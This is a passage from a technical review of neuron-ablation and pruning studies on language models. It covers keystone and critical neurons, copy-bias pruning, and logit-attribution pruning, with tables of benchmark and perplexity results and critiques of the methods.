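For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the overlap was 97.4%, so two sets of 90 neurons typically differ by about one. The lowest overlap was 73.8%, in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The choice of questions therefore has little effect on which neurons the method finds, at least when the questions cover the same four kinds of task. Further training can have a larger effect on the size of the set. Mixtral's base version has 151 keystone neurons and its instruction-tuned version has 6,400.

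The search enlarges the set until the model fails, so the important result is how few neurons that takes. When Ji and colleagues chose neurons at random in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they had to switch off 144,064 to bring all four scores to zero, about 1,600 times as many as the 90 in the keystone set. But they didn't show that each of the 90 is essential, and some may be in the set only because they ranked above others that mattered.

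A model that guessed on MMLU would score about 25%, because each question has four options. A score of zero therefore means that the model no longer produces answers the grader can read, though it may still have much of its knowledge.

A perplexity test alone would have badly understated the damage that switching off the keystone neurons did to Qwen3-8B. Perplexity, a common measure of language modeling, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Switching off these neurons raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's perplexity on web text from 11.8 to 522. Qwen3-8B's rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, yet it too scored zero on every task tested, possibly because small errors build up when a model writes a long answer of its own.

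### Realistic constants do not work either

Keystone neurons are both strongly active and unusually steady. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their activations vary less from token to token, relative to their average, than those of most other neurons in the same matrices. This suggests they might only supply a constant that later layers rely on, as massive activations seem to do.

Ji and colleagues tested this by fixing each keystone neuron at a realistic value while the model wrote its answers. They took the value from the response to one of the four prompts, using either the neuron's average over the response or its value at the first generated token. The model scored zero on all four benchmarks with all eight combinations of value and prompt. It also scored zero when they replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same layer and matrix. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, by contrast,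 worked almost as well with values from other questions.

So the keystone neurons, taken together, do more than supply one fixed number each. The model may depend on small variations around a large average, or some of these neurons may take very different values at a few positions, where a fixed value would be wrong. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Two limits of the keystone result

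The first limit is the study's broad definition of a neuron. Its total for Llama-3.1-8B is 38,912 per layer, which matches 14,336 channels in the up projection, 14,336 in the down projection and 10,240 in the four attention projections. If the study counts this way, each MLP hidden unit counts twice, and about a quarter of the total belongs to attention. Keystone neurons occur in both kinds of block, so the collapse doesn't show that the model depends on 90 MLP neurons alone.

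The random control is also a problem because it wasn't always harmless. Switching off 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B left its MMLU score almost unchanged, at 0.824 against 0.821, but cut its Math500 score from 0.942 to 0.638. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's Math500 score fell from 0.816 to 0.586, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's only fell from 0.496 to 0.486. The largest drops were in models that write long chains of reasoning, where a small disturbance has more chances to make the answer wrong. The random draw may also have been unlucky, since the comparison gives only one figure per model. Switching off the keystone sets still did far more damage, but a fall in Math500 alone would be poor evidence that a neuron is unusually important.

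Neurons with the largest weights were a stricter comparison than random ones, and switching off an equal number of them reduced the Math500 score from 0.496 to 0.295 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.748 to 0.108 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some neurons with large weights therefore matter, though removing them didn't cause total failure.

### Critical neurons that fail together

Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by how sensitive they are to changes in the input. They took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its token vectors 100 times, and averaged how much each neuron's activation changed. Then they switched off neurons one by one from the top of the list, leaving each one off, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. They called all of these neurons critical.

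In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, disabling between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely damage the model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, disabling five raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.9 to about 1.5 million. Guessing evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 128,000, so the damaged model was assigning high probability to wrong tokens. When asked for the capital of France, the damaged Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct printed a row of backslashes.

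The damage was smaller in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where switching off 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101, and switching off as many as 1,000 did not raise it a hundredfold.

Most of the critical neurons were in the MLP down projections of the first and last layers. Qin and colleagues suggest that the down projection is a bottleneck because it compresses the MLP's many hidden values into the smaller residual stream. They describe the effect of removing neurons from the up and gate projections as mild, but in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing the 1,000 most sensitive of these raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307, which exceeds their own tenfold threshold. The main difference is how few critical neurons need to be removed to damage the model, since removing four raised its perplexity to about 1.6 million.

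The paper does not specify whether a neuron in the down projection is one of the matrix's inputs or one of its outputs. An input is an ordinary MLP neuron. An output is a single coordinate of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, so switching it off would remove part of the contribution of every neuron in the layer, a much bigger intervention than pruning one neuron.

The most useful experiment for pruning tested every combination of the four critical neurons in two small models:

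| Critical neurons switched off | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Removing any one of the four neurons does little harm, and the model still works with any three removed. The neurons seem to act as backups for one another, like the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel.

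In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, halving the activations of all seven critical neurons raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but reducing them to 30% raised it to 2,194. Switching the neurons off raised it to 3.9 million, while reversing their signs raised it to just 25.8. The model seems to depend more on these neurons having large values than on their usual sign. If they worked mainly by pushing directly toward particular tokens, reversing them should have done about twice as much damage as removing them. Signed contribution to a logit would therefore be a poor way to find neurons like this.

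The same neurons were critical for every text longer than about ten tokens, including texts in five languages. They also mattered in related models. Disabling the seven found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct raised the perplexity of the earlier base model, Meta-Llama-3-70B, from 4.4 to 33 million.

### Can an activation ranking find them?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether activation can identify critical neurons. Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by activation in three models of about 70 billion parameters and switched off up to 1,000 of the most active, which raised perplexity only modestly. They concluded that activation ranking misses critical neurons. Ji and colleagues also started from activation, but found sets of neurons that, when switched off, destroyed the performance of every model they tested.

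Several differences could explain this. Ji and colleagues required high activity on four unrelated tasks and ranked neurons within each matrix, so a matrix with large values couldn't fill the whole list. They also measured benchmark scores, which collapsed in Qwen3-8B while perplexity barely changed. No experiment has compared the two kinds of neuron set in the same model with the same definition of a neuron.

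Evidence from models that handle both images and text is mixed. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied two such models with about 7 billion parameters each. They ranked neurons using photographs of ten kinds of object, then tested the models with neurons switched off on 100 other images of each kind. For LLaVA-1.5-7b, they ranked neurons by activation alone. Switching off five neurons in the language model's gate projection made the model output only end-of-text markers for all ten kinds, and the smallest set that caused collapse had four neurons. These five were MLP neurons in the strict sense because they were in the gate.

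InstructBLIP collapsed only after the removal of far more neurons, between 1,200 and 10,600 gate neurons depending on the object. The models may not account for all of this difference, because Lu and colleagues used a different score for InstructBLIP, which multiplies activation by the size of the gradient. In both models, the neurons that caused collapse were mainly in the language part, especially its down projection. Damaging the vision part made the models worse at understanding images but didn't stop them from generating text.

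### How many neurons one token needs

Keystone and critical neurons are a tiny part of a model. The best evidence that strong activations as a whole matter more than weak ones comes from separate research on how much of the network matters for each token.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP block into many small MLPs called experts and routes each token to only a few of them. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and zeroed the rest. The model's loss, the average error of its next-token predictions, rose by only 2.9%. They also report that the model depends more on neurons that fire more strongly.

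That seems to conflict with the large drop in accuracy that Song and colleagues saw when they switched off the neurons with the smallest outputs in Llama-3-8B. But the models and measures differ. Average loss on ordinary text includes many easy predictions, and a model can still get most of those right while failing at a task.

A reply on the forum LessWrong tested whether the result holds more widely. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons still rose, because larger models have so many more:

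| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The figure of 320 in 4,096, or 7.8%, also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all of these neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. That is still much less than in the largest Gemma model, so the original finding holds for this model but does not generalize well to others.

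These experiments show that the strongest activations include most of what the model needs for a token, but not that every strong activation is necessary. A few of the strongly active neurons could still be harmful.

### Pruning the least useful neurons permanently

Even if a model can ignore up to nine-tenths of its neurons on a given token, engineers can't necessarily delete most of them, because different tokens need different neurons. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and processes ten kinds of token, each of which needs its own ten neurons. Although each token can do without 90 neurons, deleting any of the 100 would harm performance on one kind of token.

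*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* shows how much permanent removal can cost even in specialized models. It used versions of Qwen2.5 built for mathematics or programming. The pruning score compared each neuron's average activation size on the model's own task with its average on passage questions and everyday dialogue. The neurons that favored the other tasks most went first, in equal proportion from every layer. These are the accuracies before any retraining, in percent:

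| Neurons pruned | Math, 7B | Math, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 47.6 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

Accuracy fell at every pruning level in all four models, although this method always beat random pruning. As a group, then, the neurons that seemed least useful for the task still contributed to it. Some individual neurons could have been harmful, but the experiment could not isolate them because even the smallest step removed about 5% of every layer at once.

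The paper sometimes describes this as pruning the least active neurons, but its score measures preference for a task. A neuron that fires strongly and equally on everything scores near zero, as does one that hardly fires. The paper notes that the heaviest pruning could also remove some neurons that favored the target task. By then, pruning had probably reached neurons with scores near zero, which could have included any keystone neurons.

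The outputs at high pruning levels are at least consistent with that. With 30% of its neurons pruned, the 7B mathematics model looped or failed to stop on 99.7% of problems. It still got 68.7% of them right, because it often gave the correct answer before it started looping. Grading only the final answers would not have revealed these failures.

### Setting essential neurons aside

The least demanding precaution is to record activations while the model responds to a few unrelated prompts, and to protect the neurons that rank high on all of them. This won't identify every essential neuron, since ranking by activation missed the critical ones in the three largest models that Qin and colleagues compared. Ranking neurons by sensitivity to noise is therefore a sensible second check.

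Tests should then remove the candidate neurons together as well as one at a time, because neurons that back each other up look harmless when removed individually. The pruned model should also be tested on long answers to tasks unrelated to the one it is being pruned for. Perplexity did not reflect most of the damage in Qwen3-8B, and accuracy did not reveal the looping in the mathematics model.

A search for harmful neurons is partly protected against deleting critical ones if it measures accuracy after each deletion, as Ali and colleagues do. Any candidate that removed a complete critical set would score close to zero, below the unpruned model, and be rejected. The greater danger is removing only part of a set, which could happen when a search prunes one layer at a time and the set spans several. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still works with three of its four critical neurons removed, and its perplexity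 is only 27 to 39% higher. Accuracy on a yes/no benchmark might not drop, but the model would then depend entirely on the one critical neuron left.

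## Pruning neurons that copy answers from the prompt

One way to find harmful neurons is to pick a specific mistake a model makes and look for the neurons that make that mistake more likely. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, did this for wrong answers that a model copies from the examples in its prompt. They were early, but not the first, to choose a fault before looking for neurons. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination*, removed neurons that strongly affected biased outputs, and *UniBias* examined how individual MLP vectors and attention heads contribute to bias.

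### Copying errors

A few-shot prompt shows a model some solved examples and then a new case to solve. Ali, Wolf and Titov give this one:

New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →

Each number is a vowel count that leaves out y, so the right answer is 3. If the model answers 2, it has made a copying error, which the researchers define as a wrong answer that matches the label of one of the examples.

A match doesn't prove that the model copied. A model that can't count vowels might guess 2 because many words have two vowels. Ali, Wolf and Titov's expanded version of the paper, published in March 2026, gives the share of vowel-counting errors that match a label. For comparison, the second column below shows the share we would expect if wrong guesses were spread evenly over the numbers 1 to 8 and every label in a prompt were different.

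| Examples in prompt | Even guessing | GPT-2 Small | OPT-2.7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 94% | 94% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 57% | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 67% | 62% | 69% |
| 4 | 57% | 73% | 71% | 79% |

Guessing can't plausibly explain the matches with one example, but it could explain most of them with four, especially since real guesses probably cluster on small numbers.

### The prediction-shift score

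To find the neurons responsible, the researchers generated 400 vowel-counting prompts with two examples each. The two example labels always differed from each other and from the right answer, so copying either one gave a wrong answer. They used 300 prompts to score neurons and the other 100 for validation.

They scored neurons only on prompts where the model made a copying error. For each of these prompts, they computed the "prediction shift", which is the probability of the right answer minus the total probability of the labels in the prompt. Suppose the labels in the prompt are "1" and "2", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.45. If it gives the right answer, "3", a probability of 0.15, the prediction shift is 0.15 − (0.20 + 0.45), or −0.50.

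They then used Integrated Gradients to divide this gap among the neurons, scaling each neuron's weights from zero to their actual values in 20 steps. A neuron should score high if it makes the copied labels more likely relative to the right answer.

The published formula doesn't quite do this. It takes a separate gap for each label, ignores its sign, and adds the gaps together:

Σᵢ |P(yᵢ) − P(right answer)|

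where yᵢ is the label of example i. If "1" had a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.20, the two gaps would be 0.30 and 0.10, for a total of 0.40. That is exactly the probability of "2" minus the probability of "1", because the right answer cancels out. On a prompt like this, the formula rewards neurons that favor one label over the other, whatever they do to the right answer.

Before averaging over prompts, the researchers normalized each neuron's scores. In the 2026 formula, a neuron's lowest score on any prompt becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This loses the size and sign of the neuron's effect. Suppose one neuron scores 0.2 on three prompts and 0 on a fourth, while another scores −0.1 on three and −0.5 on the fourth. Both neurons' scores become 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75, although the second neuron counteracts copying on every prompt.

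The 2024 version mentions only "min-max" normalization. The researchers do describe normalizing across prompts, but it would make more sense if the code rescaled across neurons within each prompt, because that would preserve the comparison between neurons and give each prompt a similar weight. Normalization helped in their tests. For example, OPT-350M's accuracy on antonyms with one example was 29% after pruning with normalized scores and 22% without normalization.

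### Choosing what to prune

The researchers tried pruning the top 1% to 10% of neurons in each layer, in steps of one percentage point, and kept the combination of layer and percentage that worked best on the 100 validation prompts. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so they compared 120 combinations for that model. They chose to prune 5% of the neurons in its first layer (about 150 neurons), 3% in layer 19 of OPT-2.7B, and 8% in layer 11 of BLOOM-560M.

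Pruning neurons in the first layer worked best in five of the ten smaller models. Little information about the pattern in the examples reaches these neurons, so they probably influence copying by changing what later layers receive.

GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM have bias terms, so a neuron whose incoming weights are pruned to zero can still output a constant unless its bias is also zero. The study also covers two Mamba models, which have no attention or MLP blocks, so the researchers prune outputs of each block's input projection and call those neurons.

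### Transfer to other tasks

The pruned models were then tested on 18 tasks that were not used to choose the neurons. Seven are algorithmic, such as changing a letter to lowercase or picking the last item in a list. Five are linguistic, such as giving a verb's past tense, and six require factual knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. This is a more demanding test than tuning on a few examples of a task and testing on more of the same, because if pruning certain neurons improved vowel counting only by chance, there would be no obvious reason for it to help with verbs.

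Accuracy rose on most tasks. The table shows the average gain in percentage points, calculated from the full results for prompts with one to four examples.

| Model | Algorithmic | Linguistic | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.9 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 3.9 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 8.6 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

The small gains on knowledge tasks fit the idea that pruning helps a model use abilities it already has. A model that doesn't know a country's capital still won't know it after pruning stops it from copying a wrong answer. The largest gains came on tasks the model could already do with more examples. With two examples, pruning raised OPT-1.3B's accuracy at converting letters to lowercase from 24% to 83%. The unpruned model reached 94% with four examples.

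Pruning didn't remove OPT-1.3B's general ability to copy from the prompt. To give the first item of a list, a model has to copy it from the question, and pruning raised OPT-1.3B's accuracy on this task from 78% to 93% with one example. Llama-3.1-Instruct also kept almost all of its ability to retrieve facts from long texts, with an average score of 98.4% before pruning and 98.2% after.

To test whether pruning helped simply by adapting the models to few-shot prompts, the researchers fine-tuned three models on the synthetic task, vowel counting. BLOOM-560M's average accuracy on linguistic tasks with two examples fell from 42% to 41% after fine-tuning, but rose to 53% after pruning. Pruning also improved accuracy on other linguistic tasks when the researchers identified the neurons with antonyms, or the languages that famous people speak, instead of vowel counting.

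### Which output to attribute

The researchers tested whether the score has to describe the copying error, or whether pruning any neurons that strongly support the model's answer would work. For this test, they attributed the probability of the model's top answer instead of the prediction shift. They also pruned the same percentage of neurons at random.

| Model, task and number of examples | Unpruned | Prediction shift | Top answer | Random |
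|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, antonyms, 1 | 20% | 29% | 18% | 20% |
| OPT-350M, uppercase, 1 | 24% | 51% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms, 1 | 6% | 19% | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms, 2 | 10% | 29% | 29% | 12% |
| GPT-2 Small, uppercase, 1 | 24% | 53% | 37% | 34% |

When a model makes a copying error, its top answer is the copied label. Scoring neurons only by their effect on that answer ignores their effect on the right one. Suppose the model copies "2" when the right answer is "3". A neuron that makes the model answer with a number might raise the probabilities of both by 0.10. It scores 0.10 for supporting the top answer but doesn't change the gap between the two. Another neuron raises "2" by 0.06 and lowers "3" by 0.04, so it scores only 0.06 but widens the gap by 0.10. Ranking by the top answer would prune the number neuron before the one that causes the error.

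OPT-350M's results fit this explanation. Averaged over both tasks and one to four examples, its accuracy was 48% before pruning, 58% after pruning by prediction shift, and 48% after pruning by top answer.

For GPT-2 Small, the corresponding averages were 45%, 56% and 53%, so accuracy rose under both targets. The neurons that most strongly supported its top answer may have been largely the same ones that caused copying, or pruning them may have helped for some other reason. Comparing the two lists of neurons would help settle this, but the researchers compared only accuracies. On the uppercase task with one example, even random pruning raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy by ten points, so most of the gain from pruning by the top-answer ranking there may have had little to do with the ranking.

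The comparison also includes BLOOM-560M, but its antonym figures are identical to those for BLOOM-1.1B in the full results, so they are probably mislabeled.

The evidence is limited to two tasks and three models, but it favors a target that describes the error. However, someone has to identify the error and supply correct answers before scoring can begin. The 2025 method from Ali and colleagues scores neurons by the top logit, which doesn't require labels.

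### Task vectors and induction heads

The researchers suggest that copying neurons interfere with the model's ability to recognize the task. They tested this with task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues introduced in 2023. A task vector is an internal state that a model computes after reading the examples. Researchers insert it while the model processes a new question without examples to measure how much information about the task the vector contains.

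Task vectors from pruned models gave higher accuracy than those from unpruned models. The tests covered plurals and capitals in OPT-2.7B and BLOOM-560M, and antonyms and the next letter of a sequence in GPT-2 Small and BLOOM-1.1B. The higher accuracy supports the explanation, but it could also come from better processing after the vector is inserted. Inserting a pruned model's vectors into the original model would distinguish between these possibilities, but the paper doesn't specify which model received the vectors.

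Pruning copying neurons doesn't seem to work by weakening induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In the expanded paper, the researchers measured how much the strongest 2% of these heads contributed to predictions. The heads' average attribution score rose after pruning, though only slightly, from 0.121 to 0.129 in Llama 2 and from 0.162 to 0.171 in Llama 3.

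### Larger and newer models

The models with full results on all 18 tasks have at most 2.7 billion parameters, and most date from 2019 to 2022. The researchers also tested Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. On four linguistic tasks, pruning raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy from 68% to 73% with one example, but only from 89% to 90% with four. GPT-2 Small's corresponding gains were nine and ten points. Llama had less room to improve, but with two examples pruning raised its accuracy from 85% to 89%, removing about a quarter of its errors.

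Copying also explains fewer errors on a more realistic task. When Llama 3 8B counted the objects listed in a sentence, copying errors made up 10 to 24% of its mistakes, depending on the number of examples, so eliminating them would still leave most of the mistakes. Pruning lowered that share to 4 to 15%.

Pruning also raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 12%, from 5.18 to 5.82, while no other model's rose by more than 2%. Llama 3 8B's scores on MMLU changed by 0.3 percentage points or less.

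No one appears to have independently replicated the pruning results. Several groups have studied copying in other ways, and their work suggests that the fault depends on how a model was trained as well as its size. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts that defined word endings in an invented language. The right answer combined two of the endings, while a wrong answer reused an ending from the most similar example. They measured how the models divided probability between these two answers. Pythia-12B put 80% on the copied answer, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B put only 9% on it. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the copied answer's share fell from 86% in the 0.5B model to 2% in the 7B model. A separate test of BLOOM-7b1, a larger relative of two models in the pruning study, gave 76%.

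*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) found a related weakness in multiple-choice tests. When every example in the prompt had the same answer letter, and that letter was wrong for the new question, smaller models' scores changed significantly. Larger models were also affected.

Suppressing copying doesn't always produce the right answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-360M with a penalty on ten attention heads that favored the copied answer. These heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct word. Pruning copying neurons probably has the same limit, which would also explain its small effect on knowledge tasks.

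### When copying helps

Copying a label from the prompt is often correct, as when the prompt contains reviews labeled positive or negative and the right label for a new review is usually among them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied tasks of this kind in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. About ninety attention heads compare the new case with the examples and copy the labels that match. About two dozen others suppress whichever label came last.

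Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, measured the benefits and harms of copying by training two models with a billion parameters each. One had standard training. The other got no training signal on the almost one-third of tokens that it could have predicted by repeating an earlier sequence. They then tested both on 34 few-shot tasks that a model can't solve reliably by copying.

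| Average accuracy | Standard training | Less training to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer may appear in the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer never appears in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The standard model was slightly better when the right answer could appear among the examples and much worse when it couldn't. These results come from one main training run of each model, and the intervention changed training rather than removing neurons. They still show how much the test prompts can affect whether copying looks harmful.

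The vowel-counting prompts never contain the right answer, so they can show only the harm from copying. Some of the 18 test tasks, such as naming the continent where a landmark is located, have few possible labels, so their prompts will sometimes contain the right one. On the continent task, pruning lowered BLOOM-560M's accuracy from 66% to 63% with four examples but raised GPT-2 Small's from 70% to 72%.

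## Pruning neurons that drive confident answers on one task

In their work on copying errors, Ali and colleagues had to describe a mistake before they could look for the neurons behind it. Their 2025 method, developed with Shahar Katz, doesn't require that description. It uses ten questions from a task to score neurons by how strongly they push toward whatever answer the model gives, then deletes some of the highest-scoring neurons from one layer. They tested it on 23 combinations of model and task in English, and accuracy on the test questions rose in all of them.

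The gains look real. Whether they come from removing faulty reasoning, as the researchers believe, is much less clear.

### Domain-specific mechanisms

The method grew out of research on shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer instead of working the answer out. For example, a model might link a certain keyword to one of the answer choices, which works only when the link holds. Ali and colleagues prefer the term "domain-specific mechanism" because "shortcut" suggests something quick and crude. They focus on the fact that the mechanism helped on the data where the model learned it but does harm on a new task.

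If such a mechanism drives the model's answers, its neurons should get high attribution scores. Deleting enough of them in one layer should break the mechanism, so there is no need to find the rest. If the mechanism was harmful, accuracy should then rise. Accuracy did rise after pruning, and from this the researchers conclude that the pruned neurons belonged to a harmful mechanism. That conclusion holds only if nothing else could have raised accuracy.

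### Scoring and searching

For each question q, the researchers take M(q), the largest logit in the whole vocabulary. They use Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to it, scaling the neuron's gate weights up from zero, and average the results over the N questions in the adaptation set:

score(j) = (1/N) × Σᵢ wⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂M(qᵢ; α × wⱼ)/∂wⱼ dα

Here wⱼ stands for neuron j's gate weights. A high score means that the neuron tends to raise the top logit.

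The researchers then delete the top 5% of neurons in one layer, measure accuracy, and repeat with larger shares, in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 40% (their pseudocode goes up to 50%). They do this for each layer and keep the combination of layer and share that gives the highest accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, these shares range from about 700 to about 5,700 neurons. Even 5,700 neurons are only 1.25% of the model's total, which helps explain why the model still works. The deletions that destroyed performance in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* covered about 10%.

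Scoring takes 3.7 to 4.7 seconds per question, so ten questions take less than a minute. At that speed, the researchers can't have followed a separate path for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons. They must have scaled many neurons together, so the scores don't equal the effects of deleting neurons one at a time.

The search needs the right answers to its questions because it compares accuracies, so the researchers' claim that the method doesn't rely on labeled examples is true only of the scoring.

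### Results on four models

Three of the six tasks are new here. In NLI, the model decides whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. In SST5, it rates film-review sentences on a five-point scale. In COPA, it reads a short premise and chooses which of two options is the more plausible cause or effect. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Version | NLI | MMLU | SST2 | SST5 | BoolQ | COPA |
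|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | Unpruned | 63.11 | 44.90 | 88.63 | – | 70.52 | 70.80 |
| | Random pruning | 63.22 | 44.10 | 88.65 | – | 70.51 | 66.00 |
| | Pruned by score | 63.78 | 49.68 | 93.54 | – | 78.12 | 74.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Unpruned | 59.34 | 63.54 | 88.87 | 48.83 | 75.19 | 88.80 |
| | Random pruning | 59.30 | 63.54 | 88.90 | 48.83 | 75.19 | 88.80 |
| | Pruned by score | 61.03 | 66.78 | 92.14 | 50.70 | 82.35 | 95.20 |
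| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Unpruned | 66.68 | 60.66 | 87.95 | 45.74 | 86.14 | 93.20 |
| | Random pruning | 66.68 | 60.66 | 87.93 | 45.75 | 86.14 | 93.20 |
| | Pruned by score | 69.64 | 62.69 | 92.43 | 48.23 | 87.65 | 95.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Unpruned | 65.66 | 70.17 | 87.61 | 42.53 | 82.04 | 96.80 |
| | Random pruning | 65.66 | 70.20 | 87.61 | 42.53 | 82.04 | 96.81 |
| | Pruned by score | 70.45 | 74.59 | 90.36 | 52.85 | 84.43 | 97.40 |

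The average gain is about 4 percentage points in three of the models and 2.6 in Mistral. Qwen has both the largest gain, 10.3 points on SST5, and the smallest, 0.6 points on COPA (three questions out of 500).

For LLaMA 2, Ali and colleagues compared pruning with methods that adjust activations while the model runs. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of chosen attention heads, and Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2024) introduced SADI, which finds the neurons, attention heads or hidden-state entries whose activations differ most between right and wrong answers, then multiplies those activations by a constant. The COPA figures for these three methods and for fine-tuning come from Wang and colleagues.

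| Method | NLI | MMLU | SST2 | BoolQ | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 63.78 | 49.68 | 93.54 | 78.12 | 74.40 |
| ITI | 63.97 | 46.07 | 91.38 | 74.10 | 77.20 |
| CAA | 64.13 | 46.17 | 91.16 | 74.98 | 75.20 |
| SADI, hidden state | 59.28 | 45.66 | 92.15 | 76.25 | 81.00 |
| SADI, neurons | 62.97 | 46.91 | 88.69 | 70.40 | 82.20 |
| SADI, attention heads | 64.21 | 48.23 | 92.20 | 74.35 | 78.80 |
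| Full fine-tuning | 90.07 | – | 96.70 | 88.75 | 93.20 |

Pruning beats all five rivals on MMLU, SST2 and BoolQ. On NLI it loses to three of them, and on COPA it appears to lose to all five. Ali and colleagues leave the rivals' COPA results blank and call their own version of the task Balanced COPA, but both papers list 500 test questions and an unpruned score of 70.80%, so the questions are probably the same.

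All five unpruned scores for LLaMA 2 match those of Wang and colleagues to two decimals, which suggests that Ali and colleagues took them from the earlier paper. But Wang and colleagues used 1,821 sentences for SST2 and about 12,200 MMLU questions, while Ali and colleagues used 872 and about 14,000. This makes the comparison between methods less exact on those two tasks. The different test sets can't explain the gain on SST2, because Ali and colleagues elsewhere report their own unpruned score of 88.87%, close to the 88.63% in the table.

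The results outside English are weaker. On a translated version of COPA in eight languages, pruning raised LLaMA 2's average accuracy from 53.4% to 56.2%, while amplifying neurons or attention heads with SADI raised it to 58.3% or 58.4%. The best version of SADI beat pruning in six languages and tied with it in Swahili and Tamil. Pruning left the score for Thai unchanged at 50.8%, although the researchers describe consistent improvements across all the languages.

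In return, pruning needs far less data. Wang and colleagues used between 360 and 2,000 labeled questions for most tasks, but found that 150 were enough for COPA.

### What a high score can mean

The scoring treats right and wrong answers alike. Llama 3.1 gets about three quarters of BoolQ questions right, so its neuron scores on BoolQ come mostly from correct answers. Only the search can separate harmful neurons from useful ones, and it tests them in groups of hundreds or thousands.

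A high logit isn't the same as confidence, although the researchers describe the score as measuring influence on confident predictions. A neuron that raises every logit equally ranks high, but deleting it has no direct effect on the answer. In the copying experiments, using a similar target had improved GPT-2 Small but not OPT-350M.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring neurons on the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. A neuron that raises all four options equally gets a score of zero. They also score neurons on three versions of each question, with the options in a different order each time. A neuron that always raises the probability of the letter A helps when the right answer is A and hurts when it isn't, so its scores tend to cancel. If the target were the top logit, the same neuron would score high on every question that the model answers with A.

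If the ranking put the most harmful neurons first, most of the gain should come from the first few that the researchers delete. Ali and colleagues report how Llama 3.1's accuracy changed with the share they pruned:

| Share of the layer pruned | BoolQ | SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.19 | 88.87 |
| 10% | 80.80 | 89.92 |
| 15% | 81.46 | 90.12 |
| 20% | 81.28 | 91.45 |
| 25% | 80.90 | 92.14 |
| 30% | 81.00 | 92.05 |
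| 35% | 82.32 | 92.10 |
| 40% | 79.12 | 90.12 |

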